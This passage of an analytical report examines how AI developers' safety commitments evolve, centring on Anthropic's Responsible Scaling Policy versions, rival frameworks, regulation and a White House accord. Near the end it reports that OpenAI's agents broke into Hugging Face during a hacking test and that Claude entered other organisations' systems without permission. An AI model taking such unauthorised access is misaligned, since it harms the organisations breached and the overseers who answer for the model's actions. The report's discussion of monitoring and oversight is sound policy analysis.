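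Daniel Hedblom, Brent Hickman and John List ran a larger test in 2019. They set up a real data-entry business and advertised jobs in American cities, varying the hourly wage between $11 and $15 and whether the advertisement described the firm's work for good causes. Mentioning the good causes raised applications by about 25%, roughly as much as the higher wage did. The workers attracted by the good causes were also more productive and made fewer mistakes.

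Later experiments found drawbacks. List and Fatemeh Momeni hired about 3,000 online workers and found that 20% more of them cheated on their main task when the employer gave to charity on their behalf. List and Momeni suggest that people who feel they have already done some good allow themselves to behave a little worse. In an experiment published in 2021, Burbano told workers where their employer stood on a contested political question. Those who disagreed worked less hard, and those who agreed didn't work noticeably harder. A developer that takes a public position, as Anthropic did against the Pentagon, may likewise get less effort from employees who disagree with it.

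The stakes in these jobs were small, as in the race experiments. Philipp Krueger, Daniel Metzger and Jiaxin Wu studied ordinary employment in Sweden and found that wages were about 9% lower in more environmentally sustainable sectors, with a bigger gap among skilled workers. Their study isn't an experiment, so other differences between the sectors could explain part of the gap.

A discount of that size would barely reduce a frontier developer's costs. If each of Anthropic's 5,300 employees cost $1 million a year, paying them 9% less would save about $480 million, or 12 days of computing at the rate of early 2026. A mission helps more by attracting the few people who can improve a model or its safeguards, since computing power can't replace them. But the best researchers also want the best models, good colleagues and plenty of computing power. Anthropic offered all of these and a rising share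 price for most of 2025 and 2026, so its success in hiring can't show how much its mission contributed.

The listing will make it easier to tell why Anthropic's staff stay, because those who stayed for the money will have less reason to remain once they can sell their shares freely. Staff would face a harder test if a competitor's models were clearly better for a long time, because they would have to give up both money and interesting work to stay.

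## Published safety commitments and whether they rise or fall together

Safety frameworks are a more direct check on the convergence claim than accounts or staff numbers, because companies date each version and anyone can compare a developer's current promises with its earlier ones. They also show whether any convergence is towards looser or stricter rules. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the oldest of these documents and has had nine versions.

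### Anthropic's promise to pause

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, set out levels of capability and the safeguards each level required. Anthropic promised to pause training and release if a model was about to reach a level before the safeguards were ready. Anthropic (2026) explains that it defined the nearer levels in detail and left the later ones largely blank because it couldn't yet specify safeguards for models several generations away.

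The policy always contained an exception for rivals' behaviour. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, traces how it grew. In 2023, Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor moving so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. In October 2024, it widened the exception to cover any developer about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. If Anthropic used the exception, it would also have to press the US government for regulation.

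Well before 2026, therefore, the promise to pause depended on what ordinary competitors did, but Anthropic did not make this prominent. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opened by calling the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) also lists smaller changes. In October 2024, Anthropic doubled the interval between full assessments from three months to six, because frequent testing had gotten in the way of better testing. In March 2025, it dropped a promise to define the tests for each level before its models reached the level below. In May 2025, it stopped requiring level 3 security to prevent theft by sophisticated insiders, and it activated level 3 for the first time that same month.

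Anthropic had a reasonable argument for the last change. The danger at that level came mainly from large numbers of users tricking a model into helping with weapons, and few employees could steal one. But the company eased a rule just as the rule began to apply. It also did much of what it had promised, including building filters to check users' questions and Claude's answers for dangerous biological and chemical material.

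### Version 3.0

With Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, the company dropped the promise to pause. It gave several reasons:

- If one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research.
- Its tests could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. Claude passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic couldn't show that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time it finished.
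- One company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. The research institute RAND considers its highest level of security, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, "currently not possible".
- Governments had acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped.

Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

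Even a developer with no rivals would have trouble with the uncertain tests and the impossible security standard. But if it couldn't tell whether its model was dangerous, or protect it from thieves, it could wait. Only the argument about competitors explains why Anthropic would go ahead. Anthropic withdrew the promise before it had to choose between keeping it and falling behind, and acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which it paused while careless rivals went on, had "not yet arisen".

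The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic will keep at least its level 3 protections against chemical and biological weapons, but security strong enough to stop most state hackers is now only a recommendation. Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it says are not hard commitments, and a risk report every three to six months. The reports must cover unreleased models that pose significantly greater risks than the models already covered. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

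A promise to delay survives in two situations, both of which depend on rivals.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Will it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and clearly no rival is close | A strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe | Yes, while it thinks it has a significant lead |
| Every rival at that level can make a strong argument for its own safety | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it has done so |
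| A rival has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

The table leaves out a close race with at least one careless competitor, the case Anthropic says it is preparing for. In April, Anthropic added that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances too, but it didn't promise to.

Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic's starting position has also changed. It used to have strict safeguards by default and could lower them if rivals didn't have similar ones. It now starts with weaker safeguards and will raise them if rivals do or if it has a clear lead. With perfect information, the two arrangements might lead to much the same result, but Anthropic admits that it often won't know enough about its rivals to tell which situation it is in. That uncertainty now favours carrying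 on, rather than caution as it did under the old policy.

Both promises to delay also depend on the definition of "highly capable." In 2025, the next threshold for automated research was a model that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. The company has since removed that threshold and revised the higher one twice. A model now crosses the higher threshold if it could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. In Anthropic's example, better hardware and methods normally bring a ninefold gain in a year, so doubling the speed would bring two such gains in one year, or an 81-fold gain.

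In July 2026, Anthropic clarified that the threshold is crossed only if progress actually accelerates. It would not be crossed if AI tools made research dramatically faster but other obstacles slowed it by as much. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's systems by November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), but that alone doesn't meet the threshold.

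### What critics made of it

Williams and Freund worry most that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They also think a real pause would have warned governments convincingly, and that a report calling the danger too high would attract much less attention if Anthropic released the model anyway. They fear that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adding anything in return.

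They became more positive on closer reading. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and the exception for rivals meant it hadn't unconditionally promised to. They prefer an honest retreat to a promise the company would break, and they value the reports on unreleased models. But they note that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out. It could have promised a minimum number of safety staff, for example, without risking its competitive position.

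Mowshowitz was harsher, arguing in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people had relied on the earlier promises and that breaking them made it harder to reach future agreements between companies and with governments. A second post called the new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can change it at any time.

Anthropic has carried out much of the plan. It published its *Risk Report* (2026) in August, six months after the first. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, questioned the methods but agreed that the risk was low. Anthropic reported in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) that it had met one goal almost three months early. It had built an automated system to find ways around its biological-weapons filters, and compared it with the combined efforts of the outside testers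 it pays to do the same.

Anthropic has also both strengthened and weakened the policy since February. The trust can now demand an outside review of a risk report. But Anthropic used to share the complete reports with all staff with regular clearance, and it now promises to share them with at least 200 people, or about 4% of its workforce in September.

Version 3.0 counts as convergence if commitments are judged by how much a developer must give up to keep them. Its new duties mostly require Anthropic to disclose more and seldom require it to wait.

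### What rivals promise about their rivals

OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already made their safety commitments depend on what competitors did. The table compares the relevant clauses in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework with Anthropic's.

| Framework | When the developer may hold itself to less | What it must still do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | A reckless bad actor is about to cause a catastrophe | Consult governments and explain itself publicly where possible |
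| Anthropic, October 2024 | A rival is about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards | Press the US government to regulate |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other developers don't adopt similar measures | Nothing specific |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Announce the change, check that overall risk doesn't rise meaningfully, and stay more protective than the rival |
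| Anthropic, February 2026 | It has no clear lead, and rivals lack strong safeguards | Keep its level 3 protections and publish risk reports |

Google DeepMind described some of its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry a year before Anthropic did. On this point, Anthropic moved towards a rival's looser position, as the convergence claim predicts. But Anthropic had widened its exception four months before Google DeepMind published the version with those recommendations, so the loosening didn't begin with Anthropic's competitors.

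OpenAI's clause is the most demanding of the 2025 versions. It prevents OpenAI from becoming the least careful developer in an area of risk. But the least careful developer could still set the standard, because OpenAI could lower its own safeguards to just above that rival's.

### Imitation or regulation

Williams and Freund count eleven companies besides Anthropic that have published frameworks since 2023. Anthropic takes credit for some of this, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind did publish theirs soon after Anthropic's, within three and eight months respectively.

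Government prompting better explains the timing of the later frameworks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised the hosts, South Korea and Britain, that they would publish frameworks before the Paris summit in February 2025. Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and xAI published theirs that month or shortly before. Britain had also asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its summit in November 2023, so even OpenAI's document followed some government prompting.

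Governments got the companies to publish safety commitments, but the contents owe more to imitation of Anthropic. Most of the companies adopted its basic design, in which a dangerous capability triggers a particular safeguard, although governments could have accepted something quite different. Some also built filters like Anthropic's to guard against biological weapons.

Lawmakers then made parts of the frameworks mandatory. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework, follow it and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, has similar requirements. Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce the most serious risks, and they can follow a code of practice to do so.

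These laws stop a company from abandoning its framework altogether, which no voluntary promise can do, but they are less able to make a framework strict. A violation in California carries a fine of up to $1 million, an amount Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. A company's lawyers will also want it to promise less if it can be fined for breaking a published promise.

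Anthropic covers its legal duties in its Frontier Compliance Framework, which is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. In an exchange with Amodei recounted by Mowshowitz, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode complained that the framework is weaker than the policy and has no binding rules on how Anthropic uses models internally. A legal minimum may also become the standard companies aim for, as seems to have happened with charity care in Texas hospitals.

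The state laws themselves face federal challenges. Mondaq's *President Trump Issues Executive Order On "Ensuring A National Policy Framework* describes a December 2025 order that set up a task force to challenge such laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with "onerous" laws. A draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress leaked in autumn 2026. Mowshowitz thought it overrode so much state law that it might be no better than no bill at all. Amodei wrote in November that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

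### Whether conduct follows the documents

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, publishes an AI Safety Index in which outside experts grade developers. Between the July and December 2025 editions, OpenAI rose from a C to a C+ and Google DeepMind from a C− to a C, narrowing the gap with Anthropic, which stayed at C+. But no company received higher than a D for its plans to keep very powerful AI under control.

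These grades depend heavily on what companies publish and report about themselves, and both editions came out before Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. The institute has since become more critical of Anthropic. In November 2026, it condemned what it called the company's reckless race towards AI that improves itself, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026).

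Frameworks have not prevented serious mistakes. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which Claude entered other organisations' systems without permission, and that Meta has also had an incident. According to Calvin, Anthropic first told Congress that its cases were best understood as a configuration error and not as evidence of misaligned goals, but later retreated from that explanation.

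### Trying to slow down together

If each developer keeps going because the others do, a shared limit might work where individual promises fail. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario Gan used, defines "pacing" in *How to pace the US frontier* as controlling when developers in a given country, or worldwide, build AI above a certain level of capability.

The July 2026 employee statement *Pacing the Frontier* asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing, such as ways to check what other developers are doing. It does not commit anyone to slow down. One signatory, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, suggested that companies begin designing the tools before the government got involved.

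Anthropic had been moving in this direction since the spring. Williams and Freund had complained that it was not pushing for regulation as hard as its own reasoning required. In June, Amodei wrote that transparency laws and similar measures "are not enough". Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that he wanted mandatory tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. Anthropic also said it would bring governments and rivals together to work out whether a coordinated slowdown was practical. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reported that sceptics saw such warnings as business strategy.

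In his September essay, Amodei argued that a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, because models were then too simple for researchers to learn much from them about controlling later ones. He now thought even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the danger. In the essay, he committed Anthropic only to admitting outside evaluators, whom he compared to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

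Altman agreed that the industry should pace itself and said OpenAI would admit such evaluators too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. This is a quick and fairly clear example of the race to the top, since no law required it, though OpenAI also had its own reason to seek outside checks after the Hugging Face break-in. Musk replied that "Dario is right" but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead hold back what they developed, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and China's Global Times saw it as an attempt to curb Chinese development, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

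Outside evaluators are useful only if they can risk displeasing the company they examine. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic hired the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. Accenture is large enough to survive without that contract, but it has the same reason to be lenient as New York's emissions testers, who lost customers when they failed cars. The magazine mainly objects that common rules would protect Anthropic from smaller competitors. Anthropic's policy recommends sparing small developers unnecessary paperwork, but a limit on how fast frontier AI advances would still benefit the companies already at the frontier.

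### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November, Anthropic went beyond its September promise. It had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that it was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work and had fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. It paused general releases of new frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse, and barred each new frontier model from working on its successors for 14 days, except on safety research, according to Freedom Bunker.

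In October, Mowshowitz took the share filing to mean that Anthropic would not limit the pace of frontier development on its own. Anthropic has now limited it, at least briefly, although no remaining promise required it to. This is the best evidence since 2022 that the company will risk its position as well as its revenue.

A six-week delay is a real sacrifice if the leading American developers are only about three months apart, because it uses up half of that gap. Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October. But Anthropic had just raised about $105 billion and released a model that led independent rankings, so the delay would hurt it less than at most other times. Outsiders also can't tell whether Anthropic would have been ready to start training in November without the delay. Amodei said the delay would be longer if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January.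 An extension would be more convincing evidence, because it would put more of Anthropic's lead at risk.

Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model can help build the next one, and to let a qualified agency extend it. He also wants regulators to be able to block training and internal use as well as sales. If a generation of models takes six months and the wait stopped all research on the next one, Anthropic's 14-day wait would add about 8% to each generation, while 60 to 90 days would add a third to a half. The effect would be smaller in practice, because people and older models could continue that research.

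A rule that applied only in the United States could work only for a limited time. Amodei puts the American lead over China at 6 to 12 months, and delaying three generations of models by the full 90 days each would use up nine months of it. He thinks the United States could extend its lead by tightening chip export controls. Critics also object to the power the plan would give officials. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, wrote that Amodei discussed aligning AI at length but never addressed aligning the regulators.

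Mowshowitz supports much of the proposed law but doubts the strategy behind it. Amodei himself says a company can still influence its rivals from second place, though less powerfully, so Mowshowitz questions why Anthropic has to race for first place when racing also makes its rivals hurry.

### The White House accord

The accord that Trump and six companies signed on 29 September commits the companies to checking themselves but does not limit how fast they develop AI. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* gives most of the text. Each company must monitor its models during training and use, appoint an internal team to check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent outside evaluator, and have an independent committee of its board oversee the results.

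On 3 December, the White House announced the first dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By the end of the month, the companies are to form their internal teams, hire outside auditors and announce how they will put the controls in place. They are to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and "will aim to" have the board committees review compliance by then.

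Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it sets no penalty for a company that misses a date. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify how to test a model. Each company can therefore choose its evaluator and write the standards it is judged by. xAI and Meta probably have to change more under the accord than Anthropic, which already did much of what it requires, so it may raise the lowest standards without affecting the highest. Amazon, Microsoft and the Chinese developers did not sign.

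The signatories accepted that turning these steps into law might later make sense. A White House task force has 120 days to report on AI risks and the dangers of excessive regulation, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The task force will also consider whether to require developers to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get around safeguards. Such a law wouldn't slow anyone down, but it would make it harder for a company to hide broken promises.
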